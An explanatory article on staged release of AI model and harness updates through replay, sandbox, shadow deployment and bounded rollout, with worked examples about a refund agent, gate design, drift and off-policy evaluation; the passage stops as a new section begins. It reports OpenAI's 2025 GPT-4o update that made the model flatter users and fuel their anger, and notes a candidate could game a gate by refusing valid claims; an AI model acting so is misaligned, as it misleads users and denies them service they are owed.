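# Staged release of learned changes to AI systems through replay, sandbox, shadow deployment and bounded rollout

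## What the four stages are and what each one tests

Staged release means putting a new version of a system into service step by step, with a test at every step and a way back to the old version. For AI systems that learn, it has four main stages. Developers run the new version on recorded inputs (replay), let it act in an isolated environment (sandbox), run it on live inputs while withholding its output (shadow deployment), and then give it a limited part of the real work (bounded rollout).

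Staged release applies to learned changes, meaning any changes in a system's behaviour that come from data or experience. The most familiar kind is an update to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, also has a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools. Learning can alter any part of the harness too. Besides new weights, *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists new memory entries, patches to skills (written procedures that the agent reuses), harness edits and changed tool definitions. The version now in service is the incumbent, and the version that may replace it is the candidate.

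A hypothetical company has a customer-service agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day and can issue refunds on its own. The incumbent version issues a refund that the company's rules do not allow in 0.50% of conversations, or 500 a day. The company has trained a candidate version on last quarter's conversations, hoping to lower that rate, but nobody yet knows how it will perform on future conversations.

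### Why a better average is not enough

If the candidate's rate is 0.40%, wrong refunds would fall from 500 a day to 400. But the candidate could reach that total by avoiding 300 of the old errors and making 200 new ones, all in conversations about gift cards, where the incumbent had been reliable.

Real updates can raise overall accuracy while breaking tasks the old model handled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models on the same questions. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, rose by 2.8 percentage points, yet the new model failed 40 of the 296 tasks that the old one had solved. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly.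 Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old model got only about two questions in five right, but a program that passes its tests is much less likely to be a guess.

Agents that rewrite their own skills show a wider spread. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the usual rule for such agents, which is to keep any edit that raises the average score. That rule accepts an edit that fixes nine tasks and breaks eight. Across five benchmarks, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks that the agent could already do. Chance can inflate such figures, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) re-ran an unchanged agent package, which failed 25.9% of the tasks that it had solved at every earlier attempt. Sheng and Lu avoided this problem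 by having each model always choose the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain their 40 lost programs.

Comparing versions task by task still covers only the tasks and qualities that someone thought to include. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more likely to flatter users, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger, a pattern known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good, as did an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update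 because of the positive test results. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began to restore the earlier version three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test was effectively a bounded rollout. It failed to detect the fault because it recorded ratings, preferences and usage, and users often like it when a model agrees with them.

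### The four stages

Replay means running the candidate on inputs recorded while an earlier version was in service. The refund company could give its candidate a batch of old requests and see which ones it would have granted. But if the candidate acts differently from the earlier version, the record may not show what would have happened next. For example, if the candidate asks for a receipt where the earlier version paid immediately, the record contains no customer reply. Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish between events that developers can replay exactly, those they can replay only approximately, and those they cannot replay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the record also omits work the old system rejected before it reached the queue.

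A sandbox is an isolated environment where the candidate can act without affecting real people or systems. Here the company would supply simulated customers and a copy of the payment system that moves no money. The candidate can now ask for the receipt, get an answer and carry a refund through to the end, so developers can examine the steps as well as the result. The steps matter because a change can be correct once complete but unsafe while the agent is making it, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out about agents that manage computer networks. But a sandbox contains only what developers imagined or copied, so its simulated customers may not try the tricks that real ones would.

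Shadow deployment returns to real inputs by running the candidate on live traffic beside the incumbent. Developers record the candidate's output but don't use it. When a customer writes in, both versions draft a reply, and only the incumbent's is sent. This shows how the candidate handles current complaints, slang and products. Developers can't see how the customer would have responded to the candidate's reply, and from the second message onwards the customer is responding to the incumbent.

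The candidate does real work only in a bounded rollout, which limits its users, traffic, actions, places or time. Engineers often call this a canary release. The company might give the candidate 1% of conversations, or 1,000 a day, which would produce five wrong refunds a day at the incumbent's error rate. It might instead let the candidate handle more conversations but cap the size of any refund. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a gradual increase in exposure, with acceptance criteria and triggers for rollback, the return of service to an earlier version. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that rollback restores the configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions in the outside world. This is a serious limit for agents, since a customer refunded by mistake would still have the money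 after a rollback.

Before each new stage stands a gate, a condition that developers set beforehand and that the candidate must meet to go on.

| | Replay | Sandbox | Shadow deployment | Bounded rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the inputs come from | Records of an earlier version's service | Tasks and users that developers write, copy or simulate | Live use, as it arrives | A limited part of live use |
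| Whether the candidate's actions have effects | No | Only inside the sandbox | No | Yes, within the set limits |
| Whether users and other systems can react to it | No; the record holds reactions to the earlier version | Only simulated ones can | No; they react to the incumbent | Yes |
| What developers compare it with | The recorded outputs and outcomes, or the incumbent on the same records | The incumbent on the same tasks, or a fixed standard | The incumbent on the same live inputs | The incumbent, serving comparable users over the same period |
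| Who bears the harm of an error | Nobody outside the test | Nobody, as long as the isolation holds | Nobody, from the candidate's errors; users still bear the incumbent's | Users inside the limits, and anyone whom the candidate's actions reach |

Shadow deployment can also harm people if the candidate is better than the incumbent, because the candidate's output is withheld. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that a silent test of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can keep a useful warning from a patient's doctors, which makes informed consent hard to settle.

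In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stages catch different faults by putting a simulated robot through six rounds of skill upgrades. When each new skill replaced the old one without checks, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations rose to 60% by the last round. With compatibility checks, a sandbox, a shadow stage and monitoring, it completed 67.4% and no unsafe version went live. Shadow running exposed 40% of upgrade faults that the sandbox had missed. This result supports keeping the two stages separate, but because the robot's "live" world was also a simulation, it is a poor guide to how much a shadow stage would catch elsewhere.

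### Where the practice comes from

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) notes that canary releases come from software engineering, where they are standard practice, and explains why they can't be applied unchanged to retrained models. Software engineers compare two versions on system measures or on how much people use the product. A team releasing a retrained model compares versions while the data are still shifting, and the shift that prompted the retraining may have damaged the new version.

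Medicine developed shadow deployment independently and calls it a silent trial. A model makes predictions about current patients in real time, but the clinicians treating them do not see the predictions. *The silent trial* describes a trial of a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. The model was measured by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It scored 0.90 in earlier testing but 0.50 on current patients, which is no better than chance. The developers traced the drop to differences in the patients' ages and in the balance of left and right kidneys, and to a new image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

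A study in Britain's National Health Service, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began the same way and called it shadow mode. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* uses the two names interchangeably and explains that the stage is used because live data reflect the real mix of cases and workflow, which past data may not.

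"Replay" and "sandbox" also have other meanings. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, a replay buffer stores past experience so that the system can learn from it again. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the buffer as part of the training method. The replay stage of a release instead uses recorded inputs to test a version that has finished training. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a company try a new product under a regulator's supervision, often on real customers. In staged release, a trial on real customers is called a bounded rollout.

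### Environment drift

All four stages test a candidate under past conditions or those present during the test. Environment drift is change in the inputs, users, tools, rules or infrastructure around a system, or in which answers are right. A version can meet its specification on one date and miss it later, even though nobody has changed any part of it, as Alenezi (2026) sets out formally in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*.

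Statisticians describe several kinds of drift using X for the input and Y for the right answer. In the simplest kind, covariate drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the chance of each answer given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The right label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the pixels are unlike any the model learned from.

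The frequency of outcomes, P(Y), can also change while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X | Y), stay the same. This is called label shift. Suppose 60% of people with flu have a fever, and 5% of other people do. When 1% of the population has flu, the probability that a person with a fever has it is (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 11%. When 5% has flu, the probability is about 39%. A cut-off that made sense in July is therefore wrong in January, even though flu itself hasn't changed.

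In concept drift, the underlying relation between inputs and correct answers changes, so identical inputs may need different labels at different times (*Drift Happens*, 2026). For example, a shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30. A customer who asks for a refund on day 45 sends the same message as before, but the correct reply is now no. Monitoring the inputs would not reveal this change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) classifies this kind of drift as visible only to someone who knows the outcomes.

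Corrupted data can look just like drift. If a supplier starts sending prices in cents instead of dollars, every product appears to cost a hundred times more. Sadeghian and colleagues treat such faults as a separate category because the system should learn the new pattern after a real change, but should not learn from an error. These faults often raise no alarm because the software doesn't crash, and Alenezi counts this silent corruption among the most frequently reported incidents in live systems.

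Infrastructure also changes. For example, a payment service that used to confirm within a second begins to take thirty seconds, and an agent that waits only ten sends the refund again. The new image format in the kidney trial was also an infrastructure change, although it reached the model as a change in its inputs. These kinds of change are grouped by cause, and one cause can affect several of the distributions at once.

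The last kind of drift, deployment response, is caused by the candidate itself, because people and other systems react to it. For example, a navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street makes that street busier. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this performative drift and contrasts it with changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a population. At the refund company, customers might discover that the candidate pays whenever they mention a lawyer, and post the trick online. Replay and shadow deployment cannot produce that reaction, because no customer sees the candidate's answers, and a sandbox produces it only if a developer thought to simulate it. A bounded rollout can produce it, but at 1% of conversations the trick might never catch on, because most people who tried it would still reach the incumbent.

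## Preparing a change for testing

Before the first test, developers have to decide exactly what they are testing and which results would let it advance to the next stage. They can easily leave both vague by thinking of a release as "the new model" or "the new prompt" and expecting to recognise an improvement when they see it.

### The unit of change

The refund company's candidate has new weights, but whether it pays a customer also depends on its prompt, its harness, the tools it can call, the index it searches for the company's refund rules, and the software that serves the model. Alenezi writes a configuration as c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), where k is the code version, d a snapshot of the data, f the definitions that turn raw data into model inputs, θ the weights, p the prompt and the logic that coordinates the agent's steps, and e the environment in which everything runs. The system's behaviour,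 B(c), is a function of all six, so developers need a record of each to reproduce what the system did last month.

Changes to serving software are easy to overlook, but they can alter a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different programs add them up in different orders, so the results differ slightly. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under nine software set-ups. Running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the model's most probable next token on 1% of prompts. Switching between two ways of computing attention, a central step in such models, changed it on 8% at low numerical precision. The changes clustered on prompts where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens, which for a refund agent could mean the borderline claims. Serving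 software can also cause larger faults. In August 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse.

The candidate is therefore the whole bundle, identified by a single identifier. If the company changes the prompt after replay, it has a new candidate, and the replay results apply only to the old one.

Rollback has to restore the whole bundle too. If the company releases new weights with a prompt tuned for them, then restores only the old weights, it will be running a combination that nobody has tested. Memory is harder to restore than a prompt. If the candidate has kept notes on customers for a week, restoring last week's memory would also delete true facts, such as that a customer has already had a refund. The company can prepare by labelling each memory entry with the version that wrote it and by keeping payment records where a rollback won't change them.

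### Three changes to Claude Code

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights. Engineers made these changes, but an agent that rewrites its own harness could make similar ones.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort, a setting that governs how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less capable, but Anthropic misjudged how users would feel about the loss of capability. It added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change.

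The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after more than an hour's break, by deleting the model's older reasoning once when the user came back. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug was not caught by human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, or everyday use by staff. It arose only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

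When Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April, it also added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

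Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and limit changes meant for one model to that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

One lesson is to test the build that ships. Some of Anthropic's staff had been using a version meant for trying out new features, so their daily work was a poor test of the version customers had. Engineers who tested external builds missed the caching bug too, so tests also have to match the conditions of use. For the refund agent, that means including customers who ask a question and return two hours later.

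The other lesson is to test changes both individually and together. Anthropic found that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. From 26 March to 7 April, the first two faults were both live. They affected different users on different schedules, so the complaints looked like a general, erratic decline and were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

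Suppose the refund company makes two changes. One shortens the agent's replies, and the other tells it to explain which rule applies before it pays. Each alone lowers the rate of wrong refunds, from 0.50% to 0.48% and 0.45% respectively. Together they raise it to 0.60%, because the agent now shortens its replies by skipping the explanation, and so no longer checks which rule applies. The company would miss this if it tested each change separately, and testing only the pair would not show which change to remove. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to try. The company can instead test 22 configurations: the incumbent, the incumbent with each change added alone, the full candidate, and the full candidate with each change removed.

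### Writing gates in advance

A gate needs at least one measure of gain and several guardrail metrics, each with a threshold. It also needs a list of slices, meaning groups of users or kinds of task that developers check separately, and the name of whoever may override it. Developers should write all this down before they see any results, because afterward they may be tempted to choose the measure that came out well. Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent, and a team checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing an improvement. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

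A threshold also has to allow for chance. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level δ if it passes an unacceptable configuration with probability at most δ. Suppose the refund company requires a wrong-refund rate below 0.50% and checks 1,000 conversations. A candidate with the incumbent's rate of 0.50% would make five wrong refunds on average, but 44% of the time it would make four or fewer and pass. If the company checks 20,000 conversations and allows at most 83 wrong refunds, that candidate passes less than 5% of the time. But a candidate with a true rate of 0.40%, a real improvement, passes only about two times in three. The company can raise that figure by checking more conversations.

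Someone who knows the users should decide how much loss is acceptable in exchange for a gain. This is a judgement about what users want, and statistics cannot settle it, as Anthropic's effort setting showed.

Overrides need the most care when a team is keen to release. If the people who built the candidate can waive a gate, they will do so when it matters. It should also be possible to stop a candidate that has passed every gate. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, some testers had doubts that no metric captured, and a rule made in advance could have given those doubts some weight.

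### Two-gate validation

These choices matter even more when an agent edits its own harness, because it may propose changes faster than people can discuss them. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a rule for adopting such edits while the underlying model stays fixed.

Score every output between 0 and 1, and let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. The change in the average score has two parts. The first, L, comes from the tasks that the incumbent fails, and equals Z times the average improvement on them. The second comes from the tasks that it handles, which have a weight of 1 − Z. (A task that the incumbent fails only sometimes counts partly in each group.) Let D be the average size of the change on the tasks that it handles, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case every one of those changes is a loss, so

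gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose an incumbent fails 20% of its tasks and a candidate raises the average score on those tasks by 0.30. Then L is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. If scores on the other tasks change by 0.04 on average, the gain is at least 0.06 − 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.028.

The first gate requires the measured L to reach a threshold τ, and the second requires the measured D to stay within a limit δ. These thresholds must also leave a positive margin, Δ, after an allowance ε for the possible error in each measurement:

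Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z) × (δ + ε_D) > 0.

With τ = 0.06, δ = 0.04 and all three errors at 0.01, Δ is 0.06 − 0.01 − 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0095, so a candidate that meets both thresholds passes. If a smaller test raises all three errors to 0.02, Δ falls to −0.0092, and the same measured results are no longer enough to pass.

Cai and colleagues prove that the probability of a round of editing ending in the adoption of a candidate whose true gain is below Δ is at most β, a bound that developers fix beforehand. The share of adopted versions that fall short can be higher. If β is 5% and one round in ten ends in adoption, up to half of the adopted versions could fall short. The error probabilities also add up over many rounds, so an agent that edits itself every day needs a much smaller β for each round.

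The proof assumes that the stream of tasks stays statistically the same whichever version is in service. Environment drift breaks this assumption, and so does deployment response, such as when customers learn that mentioning a lawyer gets them a refund. Cai and colleagues derive corrections for both, but the one for deployment response requires developers to know before release how strongly users could react.

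Other assumptions concern the test data. Developers must test on failures that the agent did not see when it wrote the edit, and they must keep the settings of any automated judge fixed. They must also run both versions afresh on every test task, or they would mistake luck for progress. If the incumbent fails a task half the time, and developers pick the task because it has just failed, even an unchanged agent will often succeed on the next try.

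After each adoption, developers must collect their stored sample of tasks again. The old sample's labels record which tasks the previous version failed, and developers have already used it to select the new version, so it is no longer an independent test. Suppose the old refund agent mishandled gift cards and its successor handles them well. The stored sample still labels gift card conversations as failures, so they are missing from the tasks that the second gate protects. They are also missing from the newly collected failures, because the current version gets them right. A later edit could break gift card handling again without affecting either measurement.

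The rule's main practical weakness is that it rejects good edits when data are limited. Cai and colleagues had agents produce 288 outputs meant to improve a harness for DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, and judged them by confidence bounds on L and D, using 48 test tasks at a time. Two outputs passed. On separate tasks with repeated runs, between 26% and 39% of the outputs, depending on how the agents generated them, appeared to meet the same target. The team then examined three of the most promising and confirmed that one rejected edit was a real improvement. The trial required an L of at least 0.05 and allowed a D of up to 0.50. By the inequality above, these thresholds ensure a net gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of its tasks. The trial therefore illustrates how small samples can lead the rule to reject good edits, but it does not test the guarantee.

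Rare failures make the problem worse. The refund agent's failure rate is 0.5%, so L can never exceed 0.005, and the permitted change on all other conversations plus every measurement error must fit within that limit. Estimating the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million conversations under the general error formula that Cai and colleagues use, or about 19,000 under a formula suited to rare events. Cai and colleagues also offer a more lenient rule, which subtracts only the candidate's measured losses on tasks the incumbent handles, instead of the full permitted change.

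Both rules limit only the average change. If gift cards make up 5% of the conversations that the incumbent handles well, an average change of 0.04 across all of them could come entirely from a change of 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80 in the gift card conversations. Cai and colleagues show how to limit the change in every group above a chosen size, but for groups as small as 5% this can require about 20 times as much data.

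### Behaviour contracts

Wu and Xu's contracts deal with slices more directly. They are designed for a team that moves fixed weights to new serving software and wants to know how far behaviour may shift. Each clause has a metric, a threshold and the slices on which it must hold. A hard clause allows no exceptions, while a soft clause has an exceedance budget, the share of inputs in each slice that may go over the threshold. Each clause also has a severity level, which decides the response to a breach. At level 1 the system logs the breach, at level 2 the team freezes the release or sends the affected slice to a safer configuration, and at level 3 the team rolls back the release.

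The refund company could write a level 2 clause that lets the candidate and the incumbent disagree on at most 1% of gift-card conversations. If they disagree on 3%, the incumbent goes back to handling all gift-card conversations and the candidate continues to handle the rest. Under the two-gate rule, the company could only accept or reject the whole candidate. A contract can also stay in force after release, whereas the two-gate rule applies only to a single adoption decision.

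However, contracts of this kind limit how much behavior can change, even when the change is the intended improvement. A candidate that corrected every wrong refund on gift cards would use up some of its budget for differences. The two-gate rule requires evidence of gain and explicitly allows for sampling error, while a team with a contract must still decide how much data is enough to show that a clause holds. It makes sense to use a test of gain for what the candidate is meant to improve, and contract clauses for what should stay the same.

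Wu and Xu version the contract together with the weights and the serving build. If performance later drops, engineers can check whether the model, the software or the thresholds changed.

### Predetermined change control plans

In medicine, a regulator can review the gates before the manufacturer uses them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can avoid this for foreseeable updates by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

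The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but a statute provides for these plans, and a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action.

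The FDA's previous edition, from December 2024, sets out the protocol in detail. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It tests the planned changes individually and in aggregate, and compares each new version with both the last version and the original. The comparison with the original protects against slow decline. If each update may lose up to half a percentage point of accuracy, ten updates could lose five points even though each one passes the comparison with the version before it. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan.

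The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan a small number of specific changes that they can verify. Retraining a model on new scans of the same type fits this recommendation well, but an agent that writes its own skills does not, because nobody can list its changes beforehand. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, open for comment until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA notes such devices can change through their prompts, retrieval, guardrails, orchestration and interface as well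 as their model. That supports treating the whole configuration as the unit of change. The FDA also includes shadow deployment among the ways to confirm that a device works in clinical conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### A gate sheet for the refund agent

The refund company can put its own decisions on one page before replay begins. The numbers below are illustrative.

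| Entry | Requirement | Where it applies | If the candidate falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One identifier for the weights, prompt, harness, tools and their permissions, rules index, memory snapshot, and serving build and settings | All stages | Any alteration makes a new candidate |
| Comparisons | The incumbent, last year's version, and versions with each change added or removed alone | Replay and sandbox | Find the change responsible and repair or drop it |
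| Wrong refunds (measure of gain) | At most 83 in 20,000 checked conversations | Replay, then again in shadow | Reject |
| Valid claims refused | At most 0.2 percentage points above the incumbent, after allowing for sampling error | Replay, then again in shadow | Reject |
| Slices: gift cards, late returns, customers not writing in English | At most 15 wrong refunds in 5,000 checked conversations in each | Replay, then again in shadow | Keep the incumbent for that slice |
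| Duplicate payments | None, even when the payment service is slow | Sandbox and bounded rollout | Reject, or roll back if live |
| Wrong refunds above $500 | None | All stages | Reject, or roll back if live |
| Reply time | 95% of replies within ten seconds | Shadow and bounded rollout | Log, and fix before full release |
| Rollback drill | Staff restore the entire incumbent configuration within 15 minutes | Before bounded rollout | Do not start the rollout |
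| Override | The head of payments, in writing; nobody may waive the limits on duplicate payments or refunds above $500 | All stages | Not applicable |

The company needs the row on valid claims because a candidate could otherwise pass the test of gain by refusing everyone. Each slice also needs its own sample. If gift cards are 5% of conversations, a general sample of 20,000 contains only 1,000 gift-card conversations, in which an incumbent with an error rate of 0.2% would make about two mistakes. In a sample of 5,000 gift-card conversations, it would make about ten. A candidate with the same error rate would then stay within the limit of 15 about 95% of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so about 16% of the time. A candidate with the gift-card fault from the earlier example, which caused 200 new errors a day in 5,000 conversations, would make about 210 wrong refunds in this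 sample and fail.

With three slices, though, a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent in any of them still has a 14% chance of failing at least one. The company could allow one repeat test on fresh conversations for each failed slice. This would cut the false alarm rate to under 1%, but a slice with twice the errors would then have a 29% chance of passing, up from 16%. The company should also write on the sheet whether it will allow repeats before anyone sees a result.

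## Replaying recorded inputs through the new version

Replay is usually the first test because it takes few resources and puts no users at risk. The refund company's records already contain more realistic inputs than its staff could write.

### The procedure

Developers begin with a random sample of recent records, because a collection of known hard cases would make failures look far more common than they are in ordinary use. The sample should also be newer than the candidate's training data. If the refund company replayed last quarter's conversations, its candidate might do well only because it was trained on them.

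Next, developers cut each record just before the incumbent made its decision, which for a refund means before it paid, refused or asked for something. The candidate should see exactly what the incumbent could see at that moment. This requires care with an agent, because its memory and databases have changed since then. If the customer's file now shows a refund, the candidate can read what happened. The company therefore has to restore the file, and the refund rules in force at the time, from saved copies.

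The candidate then produces the next step, using the harness and settings it would have in service, and a grader marks the result. The grader may be a person or another model with fixed instructions, and should not be told which version it is marking. If the grader is a model, people should check a sample of its marks.

Finally, developers compare the two versions. It is safer to run the incumbent again on the same records than to reuse its recorded outputs, though this takes more computation. The test set-up can change how a model behaves, and a comparison with the old outputs would mix that effect with the effect of the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares one replay with another for this reason.

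Using the same records for both versions also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the company replays 20,000 conversations. Both versions pay wrongly in 40 of them, only the incumbent does in another 60, and only the candidate does in another 40. The incumbent therefore errs in 100 conversations and the candidate in 80, which is within the gate sheet's limit of 83 for the candidate. If the versions were equally good, the 100 conversations in which only one of them erred would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5. The split of 60 to 40 is two standard deviations from even. If the company had used a separate sample for each version, the same totals would be only about 1.5 standard deviations apart.

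This procedure tests one step at a time. By the fourth exchange of a conversation, the candidate continues from three replies the incumbent wrote, and it might never have reached that point by itself.

### Estimating the results of different actions

Replay shows what the candidate would do next, but the company may also want to know what would follow, such as whether asking for a receipt leads to fewer mistakes than paying at once. Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation. The aim is to estimate the average result of one policy from records that another policy produced, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

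The standard method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. If μ is the old policy, π the new one, and the log contains n cases, each with a situation x, an action a and a reward r, the estimated value of the new policy is

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × r,

where the sum runs over all n cases. The probability μ(a | x) is called the propensity, and the method is inverse-propensity weighting.

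Suppose when a claim is unclear, the incumbent chooses at random, paying at once 20% of the time and asking for a receipt 80% of the time. The company has records of 1,000 such claims and scores each as 1 if the case ended correctly and 0 if it did not. The case ended correctly for 150 of the 200 claims paid at once and 720 of the 800 where the incumbent asked for a receipt, so the incumbent's average score is 0.87.

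The candidate would choose each action half the time, so each immediate payment gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each request for a receipt gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The estimate is (150 × 2.5 + 720 × 0.625) / 1,000 = 0.825. On these claims the candidate would do worse than the incumbent, and the company learned this without letting the candidate handle any of them.

The replay form of this estimate began in news recommendation. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used records from Yahoo!'s front page. The method needs a period in which the site picks articles at random. Developers run the new algorithm on the log to see which article it would have shown each visitor. They keep only the events where its choice matches the recorded one, and note whether the visitor clicked. The click rate among these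 events is an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's real click rate, and it agreed well with live tests of several algorithms. The method discards most of the data, because with 20 articles to choose from, only about one event in 20 matches. A companion paper, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), explains that the team didn't build a simulator of readers instead because any such model would add a bias of its own.

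These methods fail when the new version takes an action that the old version never took. Suppose the new version pays at once 40% of the time, asks for a receipt 50% of the time, and passes the other 10% to a human colleague, which the old version never did. The formula gives (150 × 2 + 720 × 0.625) / 1,000 = 0.75. The true value could be anywhere from 0.75, if the colleague always got these claims wrong, to 0.85, if the colleague always got them right, and the log has no data to narrow this range. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) explains that these methods need the old version to have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. Otherwise, the estimate is off by exactly the expected reward from the missing actions, according to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021).

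A system that follows fixed rules never meets this condition, because it always takes the same action in the same situation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) partly gets around this by comparing similar situations on either side of a boundary. If the incumbent pays every claim below $50 and asks for a receipt above that, claims of $49 and $51 are nearly alike but get different treatment, so the company can compare their results. To draw conclusions about a $500 claim, it would have to assume that the same difference holds there.

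Language-model agents make the problem harder because there are thousands of ways to ask for a receipt, and the formula treats each wording as a separate action. The weights also multiply across steps. Ten steps with a weight of 2 each give a single conversation a weight of 1,024, and a few such conversations can dominate the estimate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the weights by training a model of the environment on the old records and letting the new agent act in it, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of that model.

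The refund company could group replies into a few actions, such as pay, refuse and ask, if it is willing to assume that wording makes little difference. It could also let the incumbent choose at random when two actions are equally acceptable, and record the probabilities. Otherwise it should use replay only to find out what the candidate does, and measure the consequences in later stages.

### OpenAI's forecasts

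In June 2026 OpenAI published a test of how well replay predicts a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four successive models, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team took conversations with one model, removed the last reply and everything after it, and had the next model write a new reply. They call this method Deployment Simulation.

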